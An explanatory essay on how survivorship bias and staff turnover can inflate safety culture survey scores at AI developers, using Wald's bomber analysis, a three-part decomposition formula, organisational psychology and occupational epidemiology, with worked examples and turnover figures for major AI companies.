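# Survivorship Bias in Measuring Safety Culture at AI Developers

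## What a safety culture survey measures and whom it leaves out

Companies that develop advanced AI, and the people who assess them, judge how seriously a company takes risk partly by surveying its staff, usually with an anonymous questionnaire. Only current employees receive it, so the survey leaves out someone who resigned a month earlier over a decision they thought reckless. If people who object leave more often than people who don't, the answers can become more approving over the years even though nobody has changed their mind and the company has changed nothing. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members who can still be observed.

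### Culture and climate

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk in practice. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group later wrote that people had come to use the phrase more and more without agreeing on what it meant or how to assess it. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else.

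*Much Ado About Safety Culture* (2006) quotes the group's 1992 reassessment of Chernobyl, which attributed the accident to a deficient safety culture "not only at the Chernobyl plant" but throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated reactors. So the term never covered only the workers at one site on one day.

Attitudes are hard to inspect, so the advisory group proposed looking for visible signs of them. It had little faith in self-description because it expected everyone in the industry to read its account of good practice and reply that "this is what we do already".

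Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about the culture at one moment, which is what a survey records. Zohar, who first defined the term, used it to mean employees' shared overall perceptions of their workplace. *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety in the Indonesian Construction Industry* collects later definitions, two of which tie those perceptions to a particular point in time. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006) explain in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* that a questionnaire can capture perceptions, which are one part of culture, but that surveys generally cannot capture the rest, such as behaviour, values and competence. Many organisations use the two terms interchangeably, which does little harm unless somebody reports a climate score as a finding about culture.

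The questionnaire that Sexton and colleagues describe is a typical safety culture survey. It was developed from one for airline crews, which researchers wrote after finding that most airline accidents came from breakdowns in areas such as teamwork, communication and speaking up. In the hospital version, staff rate 60 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Hospital work environments affect the patient safety climate*, which used a Norwegian adaptation, lists the statements on safety climate. They include "In this unit, it is difficult to discuss errors", "Medical errors are handled appropriately in this unit", and one about whether the respondent knows the proper channels for questions about patient safety. The National Health Service in England similarly asks its staff whether they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice.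 Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, reports that 71.1% of respondents to the 2025 survey answered positively.

Figures like that one are usually the share of respondents who agree. If an AI developer's staff are asked whether the company handles risk well, the score is the share who approve, but the calculation may not include everyone who was asked. *What Has Been the Impact of Covid-19 on Safety Culture*, which scored a hospital trust's answers this way, excluded blank and "not applicable" answers. In the six surveys that Sexton and colleagues ran, 10,843 of 16,184 questionnaires came back, so the result left out a third of the people on the list.

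Sexton and colleagues invited everyone, full-time or part-time, who had worked in the unit for at least a month and who influenced or was influenced by its working environment. That rule is sensible for describing a ward as it is now, but it excludes a nurse who quit last week. Such losses may also be uneven across units. Across the 203 clinical areas in their data, one respondent in five found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from zero in some areas to half in others. Discontent can be concentrated almost entirely in one unit, so an average for the whole organisation might barely reflect it, or barely change when the discontented staff leave.

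### Why AI developers run such surveys

One reason is regulatory. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for the most advanced models, which carry "systemic risk" (roughly, the potential for serious harm on a large scale). A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. The Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*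 (2025).

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the measure gives seven examples of indicators of one. The fourth is that anonymous surveys find that "staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's Framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces those risks. The other six include leadership that sets the tone, internal reporting channels that people use, and an absence of retaliation.

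These are examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could promote a healthy culture without surveying anyone. But a survey is probably the easiest of the seven to turn into a number, which makes it attractive to companies that want to demonstrate a healthy culture and to assessors who want to check for one.

The indicator concerns "staff", a word the chapter's glossary does not define but which ordinarily means people who currently work at the company. It does not mention people who have left. The seventh indicator is wide enough to protect someone who has already resigned, because it rules out retaliation against "any person" who gives the authorities information gained through work for the company. A former employee can therefore count as a source of information about the company under the seventh indicator but be left out of the evidence for this one.

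Survivorship bias may not affect the three findings equally. Training can improve employees' knowledge of the reporting channels and their understanding of the Framework, and there is no obvious reason why people who don't know the channels would be more likely to leave. The finding on comfort in raising concerns could be more affected, because someone who raised a concern and regretted it has a motive to leave. None of the three findings measures whether employees approve of the company's decisions. An engineer can feel free to object, know where to send the objection, and still think the company is taking risks it should not take.

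Outsiders may never see the survey results. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and of their reports on individual models where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but it does not list survey results. Under Measure 10.1, companies keep records of how they manage systemic risk, which the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, can request as evidence. A company can therefore meet the indicator while keeping the survey's questions, response rate and invitation list private. If it publicly states that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, readers cannot tell from that statement how many people have left since the previous survey.

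### The aircraft that did not return

The standard illustration of survivorship bias is a story about bombers. In 1943 the American military wants to add armour where its returning planes have the most bullet holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells the officers to armour the places with few holes, because planes hit there did not return.

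Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for this story beyond Wald's own highly technical memoranda and two vague passages, neither naming Wald, in a memoir by his colleague W. Allen Wallis. A postscript adds Wallis's statement elsewhere that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits, and that Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part really was. So the core of the story holds up, but the scene in which Wald corrects the officers has no source. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the famous picture of an aeroplane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who in about 2005 put made-up dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft for a talk on problem solving.

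What Wald calculated is more useful than the legend. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime memoranda, works through an invented mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that only enemy fire brings planes down, so all 41 missing planes were hit, and 160 planes were hit altogether. He also assumes that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit. If 68 planes came back with one hit, then 68/q planes must have taken exactly one, counting those it destroyed. The same reasoning for two, three and four hits gives

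68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

and q comes out at about 0.85. Dividing the survivors by their chance of surviving restores the planes that nobody can inspect. Statisticians use the same device on people, under the name of inverse probability weighting.

The engines make up 27% of the surface exposed to fire but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes. The fuselage makes up 35% of the surface and has 39% of the hits. Multiplying 0.85 by the ratio of observed to expected hits gives a plane a 0.61 chance of surviving a hit on an engine and a 0.95 chance of surviving one on the fuselage. The shortage of damage on the engines of returning planes shows that the engines are the weak point. Wald made no recommendation for this invented mission, though a later memorandum says such results can guide where armour is placed.

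All of this depends on the 27% and the 35%, which Wald proves could not have come from the returning planes. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. Perhaps nothing ever strikes the second area, or perhaps every plane struck there goes down. The returning planes look the same either way, however many one counts. To choose between the two explanations, Wald needed outside knowledge of where bullets land, from the spread of the enemy's guns or from test firing with dummy bullets. Without it, he could still work out a minimum for a plane's chance of surviving a hit to a given part, by attributing to that part losses that hits elsewhere may have caused.

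A survey of current staff has the same limitation as an inspection of returning bombers. If hardly anyone surveyed objects to how the company handles risk, it may be that hardly anyone who worked there ever did, or that the objectors have left. The responses would look the same in both cases, and a larger sample or a better response rate among current staff would not help. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the survey about who left and what they thought.

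Wald could assume with little error that enemy fire had brought down every missing plane, but people leave jobs over pay, family, boredom or a better offer, so it would be a mistake to count every resignation as a protest. However, a company's assessor can often find former employees and ask them, an advantage Wald didn't have.

### Three questions a survey might answer

Whether the missing people matter depends on what the survey is for. An assessment's target population is the people whose views it claims to describe. People tend to use culture surveys to answer at least three questions, and current staff are the target population for only one of them.

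1. What do current staff think?
2. What does everyone the company employed over some period think?
3. Has the company's conduct improved?

Suppose thirty people at an AI developer object to a model's release, lose the argument and resign. Two months later, the company surveys everyone who is left, and the score is higher than the year before.

A survey of current employees may accurately measure whether an engineer who spots a fault tomorrow will report it. A manager who needs to know this should ask the people who will be at work tomorrow, and the opinions of former employees are not relevant. The score can still be off if unhappy employees don't respond, even though the survey went to the right people.

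For the second question, the list is missing at least thirty people, and they are not a random sample. Anyone asking it must also make choices that a survey of current staff doesn't require. They must decide when the period starts (for example, at the previous survey or when work began on a particular model), whether to include contractors, and whether someone who stayed six weeks counts as much as someone who stayed six years. They must also decide whether to ask for leavers' opinions as of their last day or a year later, since the two may differ. These choices determine the target population, and an approval score means little unless its publisher states which population it describes.

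The third question is about the company, and staff opinions are only indirect evidence on it. In the example, the company's handling of risk did not improve between the two surveys. The score rose because the company released the model over an objection and the objectors left. Including the thirty who left would correct the answer to the second question but would not settle the third, because staff opinions of an employer can also improve after a pay rise, or worsen when it starts telling them about its near misses.

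## How departures and hiring raise a score when nobody changes their mind

A company's approval score can move between two surveys because stayers change their minds, people leave, or people join. Stayers were present at both surveys, leavers only at the first, and hires only at the second. Composition change, also called attrition-driven value drift, is the movement caused by leavers and hires. It can be large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a successful safety programme.

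### The three-part formula

Suppose for now that everyone answers both surveys. Then

P₂ − P₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + x(S₁ − L) + n(H − S₂)

where

- P₁ and P₂ are the approval scores of the whole workforce at the first and second survey
- S₁ and S₂ are the shares of stayers who approve at the first and second survey
- L is the share of leavers who approved at the first survey
- H is the share of hires who approve at the second survey
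- x is the fraction of the first survey's workforce who then left
- n is the fraction of the second survey's workforce who are new

The opinion term is S₂ − S₁, the departure term is x(S₁ − L) and the hiring term is n(H − S₂). The departure term is positive when leavers approved less than stayers, and zero when nobody left or the two groups approved equally.

The formula works because each score is a weighted average. The workforce at the first survey consists of stayers and leavers, so P₁ = (1 − x)S₁ + xL, which rearranges to S₁ − P₁ = x(S₁ − L). The workforce at the second survey consists of stayers and hires, so P₂ = (1 − n)S₂ + nH, which rearranges to P₂ − S₂ = n(H − S₂). Adding these two differences to S₂ − S₁ gives P₂ − P₁.

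The version above compares hires with what stayers think now. An assessor could instead compare hires with what stayers thought at the first survey. The opinion term then shrinks to (1 − n)(S₂ − S₁), and the hiring term becomes n(H − S₁). The total is the same, but an assessor who switches versions between years will get meaningless trends in the two terms.

To fill in L, the company has to know how leavers answered before they left, which an ordinary anonymous survey doesn't record. The formula also omits anyone who joins and leaves between surveys, such as someone who joins in March and resigns in October when the survey runs each January.

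### A company of 1,000 people

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 700 approve of how it handles risk. The other 300 are called critics here, though some may only be undecided. Over a year, 10% of approvers (70 people) and 25% of critics (75 people) leave. This is selective departure, in which people leave at different rates depending on their opinion of the employer's conduct. Of the 855 who remain, 630 approve, so the approval score has risen from 70% to 73.7%. The company then hires 500 people, 80% of whom approve. Now 1,030 of its 1,355 staff approve, and the score is 76.0%.

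The score rose by six points, and the opinion term is zero because nobody who stayed changed their mind. Leavers were 14.5% of the original workforce, and 48.3% of them approved, compared with 73.7% of those who stayed. The departure term is therefore 0.145 × (73.7 − 48.3), or 3.7 points. Hires are 36.9% of the new workforce, and 80% of them approve, so the hiring term is 0.369 × (80 − 73.7), or 2.3 points.

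Departures raised the score because only 48% of leavers approved of the company, compared with 74% of stayers. Nearly as many approvers as critics left because there were so many more approvers to begin with. Someone who looked only at the year's resignations might therefore conclude that departures had not affected the score.

In a second year with the same exit rates and another 500 hires, 80% of them approving, departures raise the score from 76.0% to 79.2%, and hiring raises it to 79.4%. Hiring now adds only 0.2 points because the hires are hardly more approving than the people they join. In a third year, departures raise the score to 82.2% and hiring lowers it to 81.7%, although the company is still recruiting the same kind of people.

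If this continues, the workforce levels off at 4,400 with 4,000 approving, a score of 90.9%. Each year, 400 approvers and 100 critics then leave, and the same number of each replace them. The score stays constant even though critics still leave at two and a half times the rate of approvers. Because the score is well above the 80% approval among hires, recruitment alone could not have produced it.

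The company starts with 700 approvers and 300 critics, a ratio of 2.33 to 1. Departures multiply that ratio by the approvers' chance of staying divided by the critics' chance of staying, here 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. The new ratio is 2.8 to 1, for a score of 73.7%. Total turnover doesn't matter for this step, so if a quarter of each group left, the score would stay at 70%.

The table gives the first-year result for other exit rates, and for 500 hires who are either more or less approving than the original staff.

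| Approvers who leave | Critics who leave | Score after departures | After hiring, 80% approving | After hiring, 60% approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 70.0% | 73.6% | 66.4% |
| 10% | 15% | 71.2% | 74.4% | 67.1% |
| 10% | 25% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| 25% | 10% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 63.7% |

When new hires are sceptical, the score falls from 70% to 68.6%, even though 25% of critics leave and only 10% of approvers do. When new hires are approving, it rises to 71.4%, even though approvers are the ones leaving. So whether the overall score rises or falls is a poor guide to who is leaving, and a falling score does not rule out selective departure.

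Hiring affects the score more when a company grows faster. In the comments on the essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee writes that the company's staff has roughly doubled every year. If the example company doubled to 2,000, it would need 1,145 hires, and at 80% approval among them its score would be 77.3%. The hiring term would be 3.6 points, about as large as the departure term. Because 57% of the people answering the second survey would have joined after the first, "a change in staff opinion" would be a poor description of the difference between the two scores.

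The same employee thinks selective hiring is "very real" at OpenAI, because many people who worry about extinction from AI refuse to join. Their absence affects the score, but no survey of current or former staff would include them.

### Why critics might go first

The example assumes that critics leave more often, and the work of the economist Albert Hirschman gives one reason to expect this. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished two responses to decline in a firm, an organisation or a state: exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is staying to complain and press for repairs. People who can leave easily have less reason to endure unpleasant arguments, and Hirschman thought this explained a good deal about Americans, who could always move on. A machine learning researcher with several job offers is in a similar position.

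Hirschman's more important point for safety culture is that exit can weaken voice among the people who stay. In cases such as Nigeria's railways and public schools, exit did not push the institutions to improve, and it left voice "fatally weakened" because the people who cared most about quality had gone. If that happens at an AI developer, the company loses the critics' arguments as well as their survey answers. Their departure could then raise its approval score and worsen its handling of risk.

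But Hirschman also described loyalty, which leads some dissatisfied people to stay and argue, so his theory doesn't predict that critics always leave first. Whether they do depends on how easy it is to leave, how attached they are to the organization, and whether they think anyone is listening.

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a related reason why groups can become more fervent after an embarrassment such as a failed prophecy. If the relatively sceptical members leave, the average fervour of the group rises even if nobody who stays believes any harder. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which members who have sacrificed a lot can't bear to have been wrong, so each of them believes harder. Yudkowsky compared the departures to a way physicists cool a cloud of atoms, by holding it in a trap that only the fastest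 atoms escape. Each escaping atom takes more than its share of energy, so the average energy of the rest falls.

In the terms used here, cognitive dissonance works through the opinion term and evaporative cooling through the departure term. The essay links the two by describing how, once the moderates have left, the remaining members hear only each other and may individually become more extreme. A departure can therefore cause a later change of opinion, which the formula would count under the opinion term without showing that a departure caused it.

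Yudkowsky also warned that when a group loses its outliers, "someone else will become the oddball". If so, the example's constant exit rates understate how much the score would rise. If the critics' exit rate rose from 25% to 35% in the second year because they felt more isolated, the score would end that year at 81.0% instead of 79.4%.

The evidence in the essay is a handful of anecdotes. In the most useful one, a small faction on a mailing list insulted the libertarians. Most of the libertarians left, and most of those who stayed stopped posting. The list moved left politically as a result, but a reader of the messages would have had trouble telling who had left from who had gone silent. The idea may be older than the essay, since a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credits the political scientist Russell Hardin with proposing the mechanism earlier.

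### Do organisations fill up with similar people?

Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist, proposed a more general theory in 1987, called the attraction-selection-attrition model. He argued that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). According to the model, people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations pick applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave, so the staff become more alike over time. Schneider expected this to harm organisations by making them inward-looking and resistant to change.

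The three processes correspond roughly to the terms of the formula. Attraction and selection determine who joins, and attrition determines who leaves. Researchers have tested the theory many times, with inconsistent results.

The best-known supporting evidence is *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), which compared the personality profiles of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. The organisation a manager belonged to accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005) studied 467 employees of 32 organisations and also found that people in the same organisation had similar personalities, as well as similar values.

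A difference between organisations does not show that the people inside each one are alike. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* measured agreement directly among 2,745 managers in 165 European organisations. Agreement was only 10–39% within organisations, compared with 56–68% within countries, which suggests that the organisations were not selecting strongly for similar people.

A single snapshot also can't show how similarity arose. In *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) criticised earlier work for this limitation and used several waves of data to separate the three processes. They found that organisations became somewhat more homogeneous and that selection contributed most to the change. On this evidence, hiring deserves at least as much suspicion as departures, and an explanation based only on dramatic resignations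 is probably incomplete.

Direct evidence on attrition is weak and divided. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between homogeneity of personality and leaving. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, reviewed two studies that disagree. Jackson, Brett and colleagues found that, among 939 executives in 93 top teams at American banks and financial holding companies, those who differed more from the rest of their team were more likely to leave. But they measured traits such as age and education, not opinions. Jordan, Herriot and Chalmers found no sign that attrition was having an effect among 344 managers in four British organisations, since senior managers were no closer to their organisation's typical personality than junior ones.

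The evidence for attraction is no stronger. Billsberry compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of employees, senior managers and other people looking for similar work. Applicants' values fit the kind of work they were applying for, but after controlling for that, Billsberry found no further fit with the particular company. Such an effect may be hard to find at utilities, because few people join one for its mission. It seems more likely at an AI developer that recruits on its mission and that some candidates refuse to join on principle.

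Nearly all of this research concerns personality or general values. An introvert and an extrovert can both resign over the same model release, so the failure to find that misfits leave is weak evidence about whether critics of a safety decision leave. I think this literature is a reason to distrust any assumed exit rate, including the 25% in the example, and to look at records of who left.

### The same bias in occupational medicine

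Epidemiologists have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. They have known since 1885 that workers are healthier on average than the general population. Part of the reason is that employers hire healthy people, which is called the healthy worker hire effect. The rest is that sick people stop working, which is called the healthy worker survivor effect. If a factory's fumes make some workers ill and those workers quit, the remaining workers will look healthy, and the longest-serving will look healthiest.

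In *Quantification of the healthy worker effect* (2011), Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues measured the effect among Danish electricians. They chose electricians because the trade has no generally acknowledged occupational disease, so any large difference in death rates would probably come from who stays in the job. They used national registers to follow men aged 26 to 56, noted who worked as an electrician in a starting year and again two years later, and counted deaths in the year after that.

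Men who were electricians in both years died at 0.60 times the rate of men who were not electricians. Men who were electricians only in the starting year died at 1.90 times that rate. Illness pushed men out of the trade. Compared with electricians who were still working, those on long-term sick leave had about a ninth of the odds of being in the trade the following year and died at nearly 16 times the rate. Someone who examined only the men who stayed would wrongly conclude that electrical work prolongs life.

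Two remedies worked fairly well. One was to compare electricians with carpenters and bricklayers who had the same pattern of employment, since illness removes people from those trades too. The other was to classify men by the job they held three or more years earlier, which still counted those who had since left. The form of inverse probability weighting that the researchers tried did not remove the bias.

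The Danish figures show how badly a sample of people who stayed in their jobs can mislead, even over two years and with no hazard in the job. They are not evidence that critics leave AI developers. They also rely on Denmark's register of deaths, which includes people who have changed jobs. Culture surveys have no equivalent register of what people thought of their old employer.

### Other reasons a score might rise

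A score can also rise because things have got better. Suppose the example company gives its safety team the power to delay a release, and this wins over 45 of the 225 critics who stayed. Before any hiring, approval among the 855 would be 78.9%. Of the 8.9-point rise, 3.7 points are the departure term and 5.3 come from changed opinions (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

Improvement can also affect the departure and hiring terms. A company that handles risk better may keep critics who would have left, which shrinks the departure term, and may attract applicants who had stayed away. If those applicants arrive approving of the reforms, the hiring term rises because the company improved. So it would be wrong to subtract composition change from the score and treat only the remainder as progress, because the formula doesn't identify what caused each term.

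New staff may also adopt their colleagues' views. Cable and Parsons (2001), in *Socialization Tactics and Person-Organization Fit*, followed people from before their job search until 18 months after graduation. Changes in newcomers' values were associated with how their employers inducted them, in particular with clear, fixed stages of training and support from experienced colleagues. Shantz's dissertation on the same subject found that people's sense of fit changed over time, but found no evidence that socialisation played a significant role. The OpenAI employee's comments suggest that rapid growth may weaken this process, because recruits from Google or Amazon cluster together and bring their old employer's culture with them.

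How the formula classifies this effect depends on when the survey takes place. Suppose a sceptical engineer joins in February and drops their scepticism by June. If they first answer a survey in December, the formula counts the change as hiring. If they first answer one in March, the change shows up the next year as a stayer changing their mind. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll built a formal model of culture that treats hiring, socialisation and turnover as separate components, which is sensible because comparing two surveys can easily mix them up.

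An employee whose shares will be worth more if a product ships has a motive to believe that shipping it is fine. That motive grows with the company's value, which would raise the opinion term without any change in safety. Money can also keep critics in the job until their shares vest, delaying the departure term by a year or two. The OpenAI employee guesses that highly capable people who mainly want money quit after a few years, either to retire or to found a startup and raise far more. The employee also guesses that quite a few of the staff, especially senior ones, now care more about the work or shaping the future than about money. If so, it isn't obvious whether money raises or lowers the score.

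Another commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* says employees often think a risky decision is justified because, if their company failed, a less responsible one would take its place. The commenter finds it worrying that people at so many AI companies believe this about their own employer. Someone who holds this view can tick "approve" while thinking the risk is dreadful. If competition gets fiercer, more people may reason this way, and approval would rise as the situation got worse.

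Silence can also raise the score. If 45 of the 225 critics who stayed decide it is safer to say they approve, the score among the 855 is again 78.9%, the same as when the company won over 45 people with a real reform, even though nothing has improved. If the 45 leave the questionnaire blank instead, 630 of 810 respondents approve, or 77.8%. This kind of non-response changes the score just as a resignation does, although the person still works there. Hirschman gives one reason to expect such reticence even without threats. Writing about immigrants to America, he argued that people who have given up a lot to join something put off admitting their doubts. A researcher who left a tenured post or moved continents for a job might do the same. A survey has to be designed specifically to distinguish silence from agreement.

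### When the bias disappears or reverses

If approvers and critics leave at the same rate, the departure term is zero no matter how many people leave. This could easily happen where most resignations have nothing to do with safety. For example, a rival that doubles salaries to recruit good engineers may hire away approvers and critics at the same rate.

The bias reverses when contented employees are more likely than critics to leave. A rival might prefer recruits who are enthusiastic about building quickly, or early employees who are happy with the company might leave to start their own. In the table, when 25% of approvers and 10% of critics leave, the score falls from 70% to 66.0% even though nobody's opinion has changed. Taking that fall as a sign of a deteriorating culture would be the same mistake as taking a rise caused by critics leaving as a sign of improvement.

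Critics who believe the company is dangerous may also choose to stay because they think they are most useful arguing from inside it. If only 5% of critics left and 10% of approvers did, the score would drop to 68.9%. The critics who stayed for this reason would be Hirschman's loyal members, and a company that listens to them may end up with better conduct and a lower score than one that drives them out.

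Departures can also change the minds of people who remain. A respected colleague's resignation may alarm staff who had been satisfied. In the example, if just 32 of the 630 remaining approvers (about 5%) turned critical, the whole 3.7-point gain from departures would disappear. The formula would then have a positive departure term and an almost equal negative opinion term, and the published score would stay at 70%.

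Different groups in one workforce may need corrections in different directions. In *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) studied 93,918 South Korean medical workers exposed to radiation. For men, a standard analysis found that exposed workers died at 1.26 times the rate of unexposed workers, and adjusting for who stayed in work raised this ratio to 2.55. For women, the same adjustment lowered the ratio from 2.12 to 0.72, though that estimate is very imprecise and the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.40 to 3.69. At an AI developer, safety researchers might be resigning in protest while product engineers leave for better pay. A single correction for the whole company would then be wrong for both groups.

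## Finding out whether critics are the ones who leave

A company can test for selective departure if it knows how people answered a survey before they left. It groups everyone on the staff list at the time of the survey by their answer, then calculates what share of each group left within a year. In the 1,000-person example, 25% of critics and 10% of approvers left.

People who received the survey but didn't answer belong in the calculation as a third group. If they leave as often as the critics do, discontent probably explains some of their silence, though people already looking for another job may also stop answering surveys.

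The answers have to be collected before people leave, because leaving can change their opinions. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in about August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes reservations that Zarkesh had before leaving and that hardened over three months of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. An assessor who asked Zarkesh in November and treated the answer as Zarkesh's view that summer would make the people who left Anthropic look more critical than they were while they worked there.

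If the earlier survey was anonymous, it probably still recorded each respondent's team, so an assessor can check whether the teams with the lowest scores later lost the most people. This is weaker evidence, because a bad manager may cause both low scores and departures, and a team's average doesn't show whether its critics were the ones who left.

### Comparing like with like

Exit rates differ between jobs for reasons unrelated to safety. At twelve large American technology companies, attrition is about 9% among engineers and about 13% among sales and design staff, according to SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in its own database.

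Suppose an AI developer loses people at those rates in a year, and their opinions don't affect who leaves. It has 500 engineers, of whom 300 approve of how it handles risk, and 500 people in sales and design, of whom 450 approve. By the end of the year, 11.4% of approvers and 9.8% of critics have left. Within each job, approvers and critics leave at the same rate. The overall rates differ because approvers are more likely to work in sales and design, where turnover is higher, so comparing only the overall rates would wrongly suggest that approvers are leaving selectively.

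The company-wide rates determine how departures changed the score, whatever people's motives were (here it fell from 75% to 74.7%). The rates within each job are better evidence of whether opinion had anything to do with leaving.

Tenure should be treated the same way. Long-serving staff may be rich enough to quit, and they may have joined when the organisation was quite different. A former Google DeepMind engineer says in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products.

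Comparing critics with approvers only within the same team can hide a tendency for critics to leave. If everyone on a safety team is a critic and they all resign, the team has no approvers to compare them with, so their departures don't affect the result. An assessor should therefore publish the company-wide departure rates for both groups alongside any rates adjusted for team.

### Dismissals, closed teams and better offers

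A dismissal removes someone's answer from the next survey just as a resignation does, so both count when explaining a change in the score. Dismissals are not evidence that critics choose to leave, although a company that dismisses its critics has a worse problem than one whose critics resign.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, as reported in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved matters a great deal. Without knowing that, an outsider can't tell whether the three were dismissed for ordinary misconduct or for something closer to dissent. An assessor can at best calculate the exit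 rates with and without them.

Closing a team makes it harder to tell who left the company and why. After OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI far more capable than people, some members moved to other teams and continued similar work, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Someone tracking only the old team's membership would record them as losses, but they would still receive the next survey. Conversely, a personnel department might file a resignation under "reorganisation" when the person resigned because they objected to the team's closure.

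Departures for better offers are the hardest to classify, because people often leave for several reasons at once. Zarkesh left Anthropic only "in part" over doubts about its effect on the world. An engineer who dislikes a company's conduct may also accept a smaller pay rise to leave than a contented colleague would, and then truthfully give money as the reason. Comparing exit rates by employees' earlier survey answers partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't require knowing why anyone left. If rivals approach approvers and critics equally often and critics accept more of the offers, the critics' exit rate will be higher.

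### How little a small team can prove

If a team of twelve, with four critics and eight approvers, loses two critics and one approver over a year, the exit rates are 50% and 12.5%. That fourfold difference would look alarming in a report.

There are 220 ways to pick three leavers from twelve people, and 52 of them include at least two critics. So if opinion had nothing to do with leaving, a result at least this lopsided would still turn up 24% of the time.

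The estimate for the 1,000-person company is more precise. Its critics' exit rate is 15 points higher than its approvers', and the usual margin of error puts the true difference between about 10 and 20 points. With the same mix of opinion and the same exit rates, a group would need roughly 250 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% threshold, and many safety teams are much smaller.

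Small teams can still provide evidence if an assessor combines their results. In the team of twelve, a third were critics and three people left, so one critic would be expected to leave if opinion made no difference, but two did. One extra critic could easily be chance. If ten such teams each lost two critics where one was expected, the total would be 20 against an expected 10, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. That calculation assumes that people decide to leave independently. If four friends resign together after a meeting, their resignations are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

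### Turnover at the largest AI developers

No public turnover figures separate leavers by opinion, but they do put an upper bound on how far departures could have moved a score. The best known come from SignalFire (2025), which used LinkedIn profiles to find what share of each company's hires were still there after two years. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, and Nolan reported its results in August 2026.

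| Company | Hires still there after two years | Hires per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not given |

The retention figures are old. Anthropic's 80% covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so it doesn't cover the resignations of 2026. SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't update the figures for individual AI developers. The Meta figure is for the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) says that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because both were fairly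 small and had short histories.

Hires per departure and growth together give a rough exit rate. Hires per departure alone does not, because a company can raise it just by recruiting faster. OpenAI hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, a net gain of 4.7 per departure. Its growth of 97% a year therefore implies annual departures of about 21% of the starting workforce. The same calculation gives 7% for Anthropic. SignalFire's figures, spread evenly over two years, imply annual losses of about 18% at OpenAI and 11% at Anthropic. The two methods agree reasonably well, given that they cover different years and different staff.

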